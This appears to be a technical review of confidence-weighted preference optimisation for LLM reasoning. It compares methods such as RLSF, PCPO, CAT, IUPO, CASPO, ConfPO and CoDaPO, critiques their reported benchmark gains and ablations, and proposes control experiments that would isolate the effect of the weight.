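Answer probability is an even less reliable guide for code. *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop* (Hosseini, Tigalappanavara et al., 2026) tested DEER, which cuts a trace short once the model gives a trial answer high probability. DEER lowered Nemotron-Nano-8B's accuracy only from 91.8% to 89.2% on GSM8K, but from 89.7% to 47.1% on the programming test HumanEval. A high probability for a trial answer was evidently a much poorer sign that the model was ready to write a program. For a proof or a chat reply, where thousands of wordings are equally good, the probability of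 one wording is very weak evidence of whether its content is right.

Sampling temperature is another complication because it changes the model's token probabilities. If two answers have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 at a temperature of 1, sampling at 0.6 draws the first about 80% of the time. The log-probabilities in a DPO loss are normally computed at a temperature of 1, which gives c = 0.70, but the argument about chance draws applies to the probability at the sampling temperature, 0.80. Developers need to choose one of these definitions of c and use it for the whole dataset, especially if different batches were sampled at different temperatures.

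### What the alternatives measure

The alternatives differ in what they measure and how much computation they require. The last column assumes that training already computes the log-probabilities of the output.

| Measure | What it reflects | Extra cost per output |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer's probability | Whether the answer follows from the finished trace | Almost none |
| Answer's probability partway through | Whether the model has settled on the answer by then | A few tokens per reading |
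| Agreement among samples | How often the model reaches the same answer | Several more traces |
| Regeneration from a prefix | Whether the start of the trace leads back to the answer | Part of a trace |
| Mean token probability | How predictable the wording is | Almost none |
| Self-certainty | How concentrated the next-token distributions are | Almost none, if the software keeps the distributions |
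| The model's judgement of its reasoning | How probable "true" is when a prompt asks whether the trace is correct | One more pass over the trace |

An obvious response to saturation is to measure confidence before the model finishes reasoning. Hosseini's team interrupted 480 Nemotron traces on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, just before each "Wait" and added a phrase such as "The final answer is". They measured confidence as the geometric mean probability of the answer that followed. More confident trial answers were much more often right, and they matched the model's eventual answer even more reliably. The team doesn't claim that a confidence of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right. The model wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens after its confidence first reached 0.95.

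It is hard to choose where in the trace to measure confidence. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that confidence in the final answer usually jumped from its starting level to its final level, often within one sentence. The jump came after 13–23% of the trace in a Gemma 4 model and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b. A measurement at the halfway point would usually come after the jump for the first model and often before it for the second. It would mostly reflect how early the model settled on an answer, which may depend on the problem and on the model's style.

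Agreement among samples avoids saturation because each sample has its own trace. It estimates the marginal answer probability discussed in the previous section and requires no extra sampling if the pipeline already generates many solutions per problem.

### How well they separate right from wrong

Prefix consistency takes less compute than sampling whole traces. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each trace after 75% of its tokens, let the model write a new ending and checked whether it reached the same answer. They tested five reasoning models on three mathematics competitions and a set of science problems. Right answers reappeared more often than wrong ones for every model on every test. For GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, right answers reappeared 66% of the time and wrong ones 22%. The smallest gap was 45% against 38%,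 for Nemotron 2 9B on the same problems.

The table compares several measures by AUROC, averaged over the four tests. AUROC is the probability that a right output scores higher than a wrong output for the same problem, so a random score has an AUROC of 0.50.

| Measure | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | Nemotron 3 30B | Nemotron 2 9B | Ministral 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix consistency | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
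| Token confidence near the end | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Self-certainty | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Confidence stated as a number | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Prefix consistency was best in 15 of the 20 individual comparisons, but even its average AUROC of about 0.7 leaves many errors. With only one new ending, each answer either reappears or doesn't, so the AUROC is one half plus half the gap between the rates at which right and wrong answers reappear. The low figures for Ministral are more worrying because its wrong traces usually had higher self-certainty than its right ones, so weighting by self-certainty would have favoured the wrong ones.

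When Iwase and colleagues used prefix consistency to weight votes among sampled answers, it matched the best accuracy of ordinary majority voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. If only two answers are possible, their theorem gives the condition for the weighted vote to settle on the right one, given enough samples. The model must be right more often than

r_wrong / (r_right + r_wrong)

where r_right and r_wrong are the rates at which right and wrong answers reappear. With rates of 66% and 22%, the threshold is 25%, whereas an ordinary vote needs 50%.

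Token-based confidence scores partly measure length. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, sampled 8,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. A popular score, the lowest average token confidence in any stretch of 2,048 tokens, had an AUROC of 0.585 on MATH and 0.625 on GSM8K. Preferring shorter traces scored 0.715 and 0.636. With the part explained by length removed, the confidence score fell to 0.486 and 0.520, no better than chance, and average confidence over the whole trace behaved the same way. The result comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter model, and only 31 of the MATH problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. Still, it means that dividing by length doesn't make a score independent of length. A weight like ConfClip's could partly be a preference for short responses, and ConfClip's responses did become shorter than the baseline's later in training.

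The trace's wording may also be informative. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) scores a trace by how much hedging it contains relative to verification. Its AUROC was 0.77 with Qwen3-4B and 0.84 with GPT-OSS-120B, though on different tests from those in the table.

These results don't directly show how to weight preference pairs. Voting compares answers to the same problem, so Iwase's team calculated AUROC within problems. But a pair weight shifts influence between pairs, which usually come from different problems. Once a checker has marked the answers, the weight should reflect v, the chance that an answer drawn after the trace is right. Regenerating from a prefix comes closest to measuring v. By checking several new endings, a developer can directly estimate the chance that the first three-quarters of the trace leads to a right answer. This estimate also accounts for slips in the last quarter that c can't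 detect.

### Confidence in the reasoning

Judging the trace itself is the other way to find out whether it deserves its label. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, noticed that traces ending in a popular answer often contained errors, even when the answer was right. Their method, CORE-PO, trains a model without any answer key. The model writes five outputs per question, and then a prompt asks whether the reasoning in each is correct. The probability of "true" is the reasoning-level confidence, C(r | x). A similar prompt about the answer gives C(a | x, r), and the score is

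C(r, a | x) = C(r | x) · C(a | x, r)

The formula splits the output the same way the first section split its probability, but uses the model's judgements instead of token probabilities. Outputs with higher scores become the chosen ones in DPO, so confidence determines which output in a pair is preferred but does not affect the pair's weight.

The main comparison is with SC-PO, which prefers outputs whose answers agree with the model's other samples. The table gives accuracy when the model writes one output, picking the most probable token at each step.

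| Model and method | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | GPQA | MATH, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 84.2% | 84.5% | 32.4% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SC-PO | 85.7% | 86.0% | 33.7% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CORE-PO | 86.8% | 87.5% | 35.5% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 90.0% | 89.1% | 30.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SC-PO | 91.0% | 91.0% | 34.3% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CORE-PO | 91.3% | 92.2% | 37.5% | 49.6% |

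CORE-PO's lead is clearest on ARC-Challenge and GPQA, two multiple-choice science tests. That makes sense, because faulty reasoning can easily reach the right option by luck. CORE-PO has no lead on the hardest MATH problems, where a lucky answer is unlikely.

A further experiment on ARC-Challenge used the answer key, which makes it more relevant to checked preference pairs. Rewarding Llama only for right answers gave 87.4% accuracy, but o4-mini, an OpenAI model used as a judge, rated only 73.6% of its reasoning as sound, down from 79.2% before training. The trained model had started discussing every option at length and made mistakes about the ones it rejected. Adding reasoning-level confidence to the reward raised accuracy to 88.3% and the share of sound reasoning to 81.9%.

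Jang and colleagues warn that a model can be overconfident about its own reasoning, and the earlier AUROC figures for the probability of "true", from 0.46 to 0.67, support the warning. Scores based on token probabilities can fail in the same way. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) ranked traces by the average probability of their least likely tokens and had GPT-4o-mini rate the reasoning out of 100. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the average rating rose from 85.7 for the most confident half of traces to 88.5 for the top tenth. For Phi-4-Reasoning, it fell from 81.5 to 69.7, although 79.3% of the top tenth ended in the right answer.

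## What have experiments with confidence weighting found?

No published experiment appears to have tested weighting DPO pairs by the probability of the final answer itself. The nearest evidence comes from methods that measure confidence differently, or that use it to choose and label pairs instead of weighting them. Of the methods already discussed, CW-PO weights pairs by an annotator model's confidence, WPO weights them by the probability of whole outputs, ConfClip applies confidence to rewards in reinforcement learning, CORE-PO labels pairs by the model's confidence in its reasoning, and BVPO reduces trace noise without a confidence weight. Five more studies trained models on reasoning tasks and reported gains. Their main results all come from models with at most 8 billion parameters.

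### Labelling pairs by answer confidence

Reinforcement learning from self-feedback (RLSF) uses the signal closest to answer confidence and needs no answer key. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) builds preference pairs from ten outputs per problem. Each output starts with a different one of the ten most probable first tokens, and the model then always picks the most probable next token. An output's confidence is the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens, averaged over the positions in its final answer. The more confident output in a pair becomes the chosen one.

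For a one-token answer, the gap is the answer's probability, c, minus the runner-up's. If only two tokens are plausible, the gap equals 2c − 1 and ranks answers in the same order as c. The researchers chose the gap because a token with a probability of 0.6 might have a rival at 0.55, which is impossible because the two would add up to more than 1. The rival can have at most 0.4, so the gap differs from plain probability less than the example suggests.

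They then trained on the pairs directly with DPO and, separately, fitted a reward model to the pairs and ran PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives accuracy on two sets of arithmetic word problems (MultiArith and GSM8K) and two multiple-choice tests.

| Model and test | Untrained | RLSF with DPO | RLSF with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MultiArith | 79.4% | 71.6% | 78.1% |
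| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 53.7% | 50.7% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.1% | 96.1% | 98.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6% | 84.7% | 88.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 97.0% | 97.1% | 97.0% |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5% | 59.8% | 61.1% |

With DPO, accuracy fell in all four mathematics comparisons, and calibration got worse in five of the six comparisons overall. With PPO, accuracy and calibration each improved in four comparisons.

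The labels are noisy, which may explain the difference. On a benchmark of mathematics solutions, the reward models trained on these pairs picked the better solution 76% and 81% of the time, compared with 97% for reward models trained on human preferences. A reward model learns a pattern that fits many pairs, which averages out some of the noise, whereas DPO trains the policy directly on each pair. RLSF also weights every pair equally, so a pair with confidences of 0.99 and 0.98 counts as much as one with 0.99 and 0.30. Weighting pairs by the difference in confidence, as CW-PO does, would be an obvious addition. *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2024) similarly builds an estimate of each generated pair's reliability into DPO.

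The Qwen baseline is oddly low. The model, fine-tuned on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, scored 53.7% on GSM8K, while Jang's team measured 90.0% for Qwen2.5 7B without further training in the CORE-PO experiments. The prompt or the answer extraction may have lowered the baseline score, in which case some of the PPO gain could come from better-formatted answers.

RLSF may help current reasoning models less. It relies on an earlier finding that answers that follow written reasoning tend to be more confident than immediate answers. Training a model to prefer confident answers therefore partly teaches it to write out its reasoning. Reasoning models already do this, and their confidence is usually close to 1 by the time they answer.

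### A weight on the loss

Probability-consistent preference optimization (PCPO) does multiply each pair's DPO loss by a number computed from the policy's own token probabilities. But the number measures how similar two responses are. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Probability-Consistent Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, match up the tokens that appear in both responses and score each match by

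exp(−|log p⁺ − log p⁻|)

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the token's probabilities in the chosen and the rejected response. This is simply the smaller probability divided by the larger. A token with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.45 scores 0.5, and a token with 0.2 in both responses scores a full 1, although the model was unsure of it both times. The pair's weight is the sum of these scores divided by the length of the rejected response.

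The method uses the weight to select training pairs and to scale their loss. For each problem, the model writes 16 responses and a program checks the answers. The method finds the right responses closest in wording to each wrong one and keeps the pair with the highest weight. The training loss is that weight times the sum of the DPO loss and the term Pang and colleagues use to raise the chosen output's probability.

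After two rounds of training with confidence weighting, Llama 3 8B scored 82.8% on GSM8K and 33.2% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. With Pang's method, it scored 81.1% and 30.6%. Confidence weighting also beat Pang's method by 1.3 points on GSM8K and 3.4 points on MATH-500 for Mathstral 7B, and by 0.3 and 0.4 points for Qwen2.5 7B.

To test their loss on its own, Yang and colleagues compared it with plain DPO on the same pairs, and their loss did better on all four tests after two rounds. But it adds both Pang's term and the weight to DPO, so either could be responsible. A separate experiment, meant to show that PCPO's pairs suit other losses, provides a better control. In it, they trained Llama on those pairs for one round with Pang's loss and no weight.

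| Loss, on PCPO's pairs | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 80.6% | 30.4% | 7.4% | 7.5% |
| DPO with Pang's term | 80.0% | 30.6% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| DPO with Pang's term, both weighted | 80.1% | 32.2% | 7.9% | 15.0% |

If the last two runs used the same settings, the difference between them is the effect of the weight. The 10-point gain on AMC 2023 is four problems out of 40, and the gain on MATH-500 is eight out of 500. When the model's most common answer out of eight attempts is scored, the weighted version is 0.5 points ahead on GSM8K, tied on AMC, and behind by 0.8 points on MATH-500 and 1.2 on OlympiadBench. These results don't clearly show that the weight helps or hurts.

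The weight may also have little further effect after it is used to select the pairs. In the paper's worked example, two right and two wrong responses form four possible pairs, with weights of 0.791, 0.793, 0.559 and 0.525. Selection keeps the first two, which then count almost equally in the loss.

### Confidence inside the sigmoid

Two other methods include confidence in the margin. *CAT* (confidence-adaptive thinking; Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to shorten traces without losing accuracy. It measures confidence as self-certainty over the whole output. Most of its pairs consist of two correct solutions, with the shorter one preferred. The rest consist of two wrong solutions, with the longer one preferred, on the theory that the model stopped too soon. CAT favours candidate pairs that differ a lot in both length and self-certainty.

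The loss builds on SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token:

loss = −log σ( β⁺ A⁺ − β⁻ A⁻ − γ )

A⁺ and A⁻ are the averages for the chosen and rejected outputs, and γ is the lead that the chosen output should have. Ordinary SimPO uses the same β on both sides. For two right solutions, CAT uses

β⁺ = β σ(ρ⁺) and β⁻ = β σ(1/ρ⁻), with ρ = S/√n

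where S is an output's self-certainty and n its length in tokens. (The square root is the setting for the 7-billion-parameter model.)

In one of the paper's examples, two traces for the same problem have self-certainties of 17.8 and 17.1 and lengths of 573 and 981 tokens. If they formed a pair, β⁺ would be 0.68β and β⁻ would be 0.86β. Confidence has very little effect on these factors. Lowering the shorter trace's self-certainty from 17.8 to 16.6, the lowest value in the example, changes its factor from 0.68 to 0.67. Lengthening a trace from 500 to 4,000 tokens at a self-certainty of 17 changes the factor from 0.68 to 0.57. Unless self-certainty varies much more across the training data than in this example, the factors mostly reflect length.

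Unequal factors also change the margin's starting value. Suppose both traces average a log-probability of −0.3 per token. With CAT's settings of β = 200 and γ = 1, ordinary SimPO starts this pair at a margin of −1, which scales the update by 0.73. With the two factors above, the margin starts at about +10 and the update is close to zero. By the published formula, then, the loss would train mainly on pairs whose chosen trace is clearly less probable per token than the rejected one, which is a large change in the selection of pairs and has little to do with confidence.

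There is also a DPO version, which avoids this problem because both log-ratios start at zero. The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with all versions trained on the same pairs.

| Loss | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 91.7% | 53.3% | 49.2% |
| SimPO | 93.6% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| SimPO with CAT's factors | 93.9% | 58.9% | 54.0% |
| SimPO with CAT's factors, minus self-certainty | 93.2% | 53.3% | 51.0% |
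| DPO | 92.7% | 53.3% | 50.7% |
| DPO with CAT's factors | 93.8% | 58.9% | 53.0% |

The DPO comparison is the cleanest evidence in these five studies that a confidence-based term in the loss can help. Accuracy, averaged over three runs, rose on all three tests with the same preference pairs. The largest gain, 5.6 points on AIME 2024, is also the least certain because the test has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to five more correct answers out of 90 across the three runs.

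It is less clear that confidence produced the gain. In the DPO version, CAT's factors lower β for both outputs and push the rejected output down harder than they pull the chosen one up. Fixed values of 0.68β for the chosen output and 0.86β for the rejected one would do the same without measuring confidence, but Jiang and colleagues don't report testing them. The closest run they report removed self-certainty, and the gains disappeared. But if removing self-certainty means setting S to 1, the factors become about 0.51 and 1.00 for nearly every pair, so the average scale changed too. Replacing each S with the dataset's average would have kept the scale. They also chose two of the method's settings based on results on MATH-500, one of the three tests.

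Even if self-certainty had an effect, it would be weak evidence about answer confidence, because 1,765 of this model's 1,895 pairs contain two correct solutions. The preference in those pairs depends on length, so errors in the final answer or by the checker are not the main source of noise.

Uncertainty-Aware Iterative Preference Optimization, or IUPO, works at the level of tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Iterative Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, multiply each token's probability by the gap between the two most probable tokens at that position. This is RLSF's signal, but computed over the whole output. Where the gap is below 0.3, the method also lowers the multipliers of the next five tokens, on the grounds that errors tend to follow doubtful tokens. (As printed, the formula gives the fifth token a multiplier of zero, which has no logarithm,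 so the code must differ from it.)

Since the margin uses logarithms, the multipliers become a separate term:

m′ = m + β (D⁺ − D⁻)

D⁺ and D⁻ are the sums of the logarithms of the gaps in the chosen and rejected responses, so each is zero when the model is completely confident in the response and negative otherwise. If training treats the gaps as constants, they shift the margin and so change the influence of the whole pair rather than of particular tokens. Suppose m = 0, β = 0.1, and ten tokens of the chosen response have a gap of 0.2 while every other gap is 1. The margin falls to −1.6, and the factor that scales the update rises from 0.50 to 0.83. If the ten low-gap tokens are in the rejected response instead, the factor falls to 0.17. Doubt about the chosen response therefore increases a pair's influence, whereas a confidence weight would reduce it. If gradients flow through the gaps,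 training also widens them in chosen responses and narrows them in rejected ones.

Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to write database queries, write programs and solve mathematics problems. They checked the results with a program and rebuilt the preference pairs from the updated policy before each of three rounds. Averaged over six tests, Llama scored 53.9% with plain DPO and 57.4% with IUPO, which the paper reports as a gain of 3.6 points. Mistral gained 2.1 points.

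About half of Llama's gain comes from HumanEval, where its score rose from 38.4% to 49.0%. Llama had scored 59.2% on that test before the researchers fine-tuned it on their own data, so IUPO recovered only part of the drop from fine-tuning. The gains on GSM8K and MATH were 1.2 and 0.4 points.

The headline figure also compares three rounds of IUPO with one of DPO. After one round, IUPO led by 2.2 points, or 0.9 without HumanEval. The ablation that removes the confidence term seems to have dropped the extra rounds too, since its scores on the two database tests, 50.8% and 52.5%, are identical to those of the one-round DPO baseline. It therefore may not isolate what the term adds. The fair comparison would be three rounds of plain DPO with fresh pairs each time. Extra data may matter as much as extra rounds. One round of IUPO with three times the data averaged 53.9% on three of the tests, compared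 with 54.1% for three rounds.

### Skipping the confident steps

CASPO, short for confidence-aware step-wise preference optimization, discards the examples that a confidence weight would favour. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Aware Alignment Makes Reasoning LLMs More Reliable*, divide each trace into steps and have a stronger model judge whether each step is correct. They measure confidence by entropy, which is low when the next-token distributions are concentrated. The entropy and the verdict together decide what happens to a step:

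- If the step is correct and the model was confident, CASPO leaves it out.
- If the step is correct but the model was unsure, it becomes the chosen side of a pair. The rejected side is a competing step that the model finds highly probable.
- If the step is wrong, it becomes the rejected side, with a correct step as the chosen one.

Training runs for three rounds with the plain DPO loss. Its goal is to make the model confident in the correct steps, so it makes sense to skip steps where the model is already confident.

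Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 64.8% to 76.6% with CASPO and to 71.2% with DPO. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.184 to 0.081 with CASPO and to 0.142 with DPO. Across five mathematics tests, CASPO averaged 48.8% and the best competing training method averaged 47.5%. The gains may come from using the stronger model to judge every step rather than from the confidence rule. Also training on the confident correct steps, paired in the same way, would show what the rule adds.

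Some of the paper's numbers need independent replication. The paper reports scores for CaT, a search method that abandons uncertain branches while the trained model answers a question. In all 15 comparisons outside mathematics, the score with CaT is 1.05 times the score without it, to within 0.1 of a point, and separate measurements rarely have such a constant ratio. The paper also reports two different final OlympiadBench scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training, 43.8% in the main results and 38.7% in the discussion of repeated rounds.

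### What the comparisons hold fixed

| Method | Confidence signal | Is it the final answer's own probability? | Where it enters | Same pairs with and without it in the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLSF | Gap between the top two tokens in the answer | Nearly | Decides which output is preferred | It doesn't change the loss |
| PCPO | Similarity of token probabilities in the two responses | No | Selects pairs and multiplies the loss | Yes, for one round |
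| IUPO | Gap between the top two tokens, over the whole output | No | Shifts the margin | Unclear |
| CAT | Self-certainty of the whole output, combined with length | No | Selects pairs and scales each side of the margin | Yes |
| CASPO | Entropy of each reasoning step | No | Selects the steps to train on | It doesn't change the loss |

RLSF uses the signal closest to answer confidence, but it uses that signal to label which trace is preferred, not to weight the loss. The methods that change the loss use other signals. RLSF's poor results with DPO aren't direct evidence against confidence weighting, because weighting doesn't change the labels. If a program has already marked the answers, low confidence would shrink a pair's update but couldn't reverse the preference.

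Using confidence to select preference pairs changes which pairs the model trains on. In CAT's ablation, where both runs used the modified loss, selecting pairs by length and correctness alone gave 50.5% on GPQA, and adding self-certainty as a criterion gave 54.0%. That gain is at least as large as the one from the modified loss. The final score of a complete method doesn't show how much of the improvement came from pair selection and how much from the loss.

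The size of the updates is harder to keep fixed. PCPO's weights in the worked example are about 0.79, so its weighted loss is about a fifth smaller than the unweighted one. Adam cancels most of the effect of a constant reduction like this. But CAT's factors also change the balance between the two sides, and Adam doesn't undo that change.

### Controls that would isolate the weight

A developer could test this directly with only two training runs, one with the product weight and one without, using pairs built from checked answers as Pang and colleagues did. The developer could first check the spread of the weights, because if saturation has made them nearly equal, there is almost nothing to test. Measuring confidence partway through the trace might then give a usable spread, but it would test a different signal.

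The most informative control is to shuffle the weights randomly among the pairs, which keeps the average weight and the effective sample size the same. If the shuffled run does as well as the real one, the gain came from smaller or more uneven updates, not from confidence. Shuffling only among pairs of similar length would show whether confidence helps beyond what length explains. Confident pairs probably come more often from easy problems, and shuffling only among pairs from the same problem would show whether confidence helps beyond what difficulty explains.

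Comparing confidence weighting with a hard filter, which keeps the most confident pairs at equal weight and drops the rest, tests whether the exact weights matter or whether removing doubtful pairs is enough. For a fair comparison, the filter should leave the same effective sample size. If weighting gives a batch of 128 pairs an effective size of 67, for example, the filter should keep the 67 most confident pairs. If the filter works as well as weighting, it is the better choice because it skips nearly half of the training computation. Training on 67 randomly chosen pairs would show how much accuracy depends on the amount of data alone.

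Weighting also shrinks the updates, so the developer should tune the unweighted baseline separately, trying several learning rates and values of β with as many trials as the weighted version gets. Those trials should use problems that don't appear in the final test.

These experiments need to be large enough to detect a difference of about one point, the size of most gains in this literature. If one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of the problems, the difference between their scores on a 500-problem test has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Reducing it to 0.5 points takes about 4,000 problems. Chance variation between training runs adds to this error. If scores have a standard deviation of one point from run to run, each version needs eight runs to reduce the standard error from this variation to 0.5 points.

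## When are low-confidence examples the most useful?

In the earlier example, the model gave "56" a probability of only 0.05 as the answer to 7 × 8, so it has something to learn from that pair. But multiplying the pair's loss by 0.05 makes the update 20 times smaller. If low confidence reflects gaps in the model's knowledge and not just noise, confidence weighting shrinks the updates from some of the most useful examples.

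The gradient for the answer itself supports this objection. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. For a one-token answer with probability c, the gradient of log c with respect to the answer's logit is 1 − c. This is 0.95 at c = 0.05 and 0.05 at c = 0.95, so without weighting, the gradient is 19 times larger for the answer the model rarely gives. Weighting by confidence multiplies the gradient by c, giving c(1 − c), which is 0.0475 in both cases.

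### Unsure tokens within a response

*ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon et al., 2025) trains only on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. It builds on SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference model, and keeps a token only if its probability is no higher than the average token probability in its response. About 40% of tokens qualify at the start of training and 45–49% at the end.

In one example from the ConfPO paper, a prompt asks for the first of five numbers in descending order. The rejected response lists the numbers in the wrong order, starting with 22, and then answers "1". The model gave that "1" a low probability, so ConfPO trains on it. A confidence weight would reduce the whole pair's influence on training because of the same token.

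ConfPO beat SimPO on both chat benchmarks for all four models tested, although the gains on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 were only 0.3 to 2.1 points. The controls are more informative because they show that the choice of tokens matters, at least in chat. Mistral scored 27.1% with SimPO, 28.9% when trained only on low-probability tokens, and 23.3% when trained on the same proportion of randomly chosen tokens. Training only on high-probability tokens gave no improvement over the starting model. Yoon and colleagues did not test reasoning tasks.

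Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Non-Human-Like Reasoning Path Preference Optimization*, use low confidence to decide where to build a pair. Their method, CGPO, has four steps:

1. The policy writes a solution, and the software finds its least probable token.
2. A reward model scores the eight most probable tokens for that position.
3. The policy continues from the best-scoring token and from the worst-scoring one. Each continuation stops at the end of the solution or at the next very improbable token.
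4. The two continuations form a DPO pair, and the text before them becomes part of the prompt.

Across seven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, CGPO raised average accuracy from 83.7% to 85.8% on GSM8K and from 57.3% to 58.5% on MATH. Step-DPO, an earlier method that builds pairs around the first wrong step, reached 84.5% on GSM8K and 57.9% on MATH with the same number of pairs.

The motivation for CGPO was a study of 200 wrong solutions, half from each of two models. GPT-5 located the first error in each solution, and in 75% of the solutions that error came after the least probable token. This is weak evidence that low confidence warns of errors, because the study didn't examine correct solutions, which also have a least probable token. Also, if first errors typically occur three-quarters of the way through a solution, a token chosen at random would precede them about 75% of the time.

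Other tests suggest that much of CGPO's gain comes from the reward model's labels. When Lu and colleagues replaced the reward model with the policy's own ranking of the eight tokens, the gain for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 4.6 points to 2.0 on GSM8K and from 1.4 to 0.2 on MATH. Cutting Step-DPO's existing data at low-confidence points didn't improve on the original cuts. Low-confidence points may be good places to compare continuations, but the model still needs an outside signal to identify the better one.

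A token can be improbable even when the model is confident in its final answer. In CGPO's data, conjunctions made up 9.2% of the least probable tokens but only 4.0% of all tokens, while numbers were about equally common in both groups (18.0% and 17.5%). The probability may be split between "then" and "so", or between two valid methods that lead to the same result.

ConfPO and CGPO don't directly conflict with a confidence weight on pairs, so a developer could combine either method with one. ConfPO compares each token with the average for its own response, and CGPO picks a position within each solution. Neither gives an unsure response more influence than a sure one.

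### More weight for mistakes

The *Plug-and-Play Training Framework for Preference Optimization* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2024) does favour some pairs over others. Its models are now old, but its rule is close to the reverse of confidence weighting. The policy answers each mathematics problem 16 times. If R answers are right and E are wrong, the weight is about

w = 1 + E / (16R)

If no answer is right, the formula becomes 1 + E/16. A problem the model solves 8 times out of 16 gets a weight of 1.06, one it solves once gets 1.94, and one it never solves gets 2. The chosen response is one of the model's correct solutions, or the dataset's solution if the model has none. The rejected response contains the model's most common wrong answer.

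The weight goes inside the sigmoid, so its effect changes during training. With a weight of 2, the update is scaled by 2σ(−2m), where m is the margin. This factor is twice the ordinary one at m = 0, smaller than the ordinary one once m exceeds about 0.9, and a tenth as large at m = 3. The difficult pairs therefore get larger updates early in training than they would without the weight, and smaller ones later.

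Ma and colleagues added the weight to four preference losses and tested each on three models. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose in eight of the twelve comparisons, stayed the same in two and fell in two. With DPO the gains were 0.8, 1.8 and 1.0 points, or four to nine of the 500 problems. The results lean in favour of the method, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

In *Omni-DPO* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a pair gets a large weight if it is both reliable and poorly learned. The weight is the product of two factors:

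- The quality factor is σ(η(S⁺ − S⁻)), where S⁺ and S⁻ are scores that an outside judge gives the two responses and η is a constant.
- The performance factor is (1 − σ(m̄ − τ))^γ, where m̄ is β times the gap in average log-probability per token between the chosen and rejected responses, and τ and γ are constants. It falls as the model learns to prefer the chosen response.

The performance factor resembles DPO's own σ(−m), so it strengthens an emphasis DPO already has. Peng and colleagues argue that with the quality factor alone, the model would keep training on clear pairs it has already learned, and their loss curves show overfitting in that case. A simpler performance factor based on DPO's margin made training unstable.

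A Llama 3 8B base model trained with Omni-DPO had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score of 23.8%, compared with 19.4% when trained with SimPO. Gemma 2 9B scored 67.1% on Arena-Hard with Omni-DPO and 59.1% with SimPO. These gains may not come from Omni-DPO's weights alone, because it also adds a term that directly raises the probability of some good responses.

This seems to contradict FocalPO, where favouring incorrectly ranked pairs did worse than plain DPO. A plausible explanation is that the model ranks some pairs "incorrectly" because their labels are wrong. Omni-DPO's quality factor reduces the influence of doubtful pairs before the performance factor increases it. This protection is partial, because a pair with equal scores still has a quality factor of 0.5.

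### Combining confidence with difficulty

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, give more weight both to confident reasoning and to questions of medium difficulty. Their method, CoDaPO, modifies GRPO, the group-based reinforcement learning algorithm that ConfClip also builds on. Each question gets the value

v = c̄ · (1 − 4(d − ½)²)

Here c̄ is the geometric mean token probability over the group, not the probability of the final answer, and d is the share of wrong responses. Suppose two of eight responses are wrong and c̄ is 0.85. Then d is 0.25, the difficulty factor is 0.75, and v is 0.85 × 0.75 ≈ 0.64. With four wrong responses and the same c̄, v rises to 0.85. If all eight are right or all are wrong, v is zero.

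The difficulty factor can also be written as 4d(1 − d). If a question has only two possible answers, this is four times the product of their marginal probabilities, the weight derived earlier for raising average accuracy.

CoDaPO multiplies each question's update by v. It then picks the four questions with the highest v in a batch of 16 and repeats each one four times to generate new responses. For a question the model solves 5% of the time, the 32 new responses have an 81% chance of including a right one, compared with 34% for eight. But the method is unlikely to choose such a question, because the first eight responses are all wrong two-thirds of the time, which makes v zero.

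On seven mathematics tests, CoDaPO averaged 41.3% with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 46.7% with a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 39.1% and 44.6% for plain GRPO trained for the same number of steps. CoDaPO also drops GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model and averages the loss differently, which may account for some of the gain.

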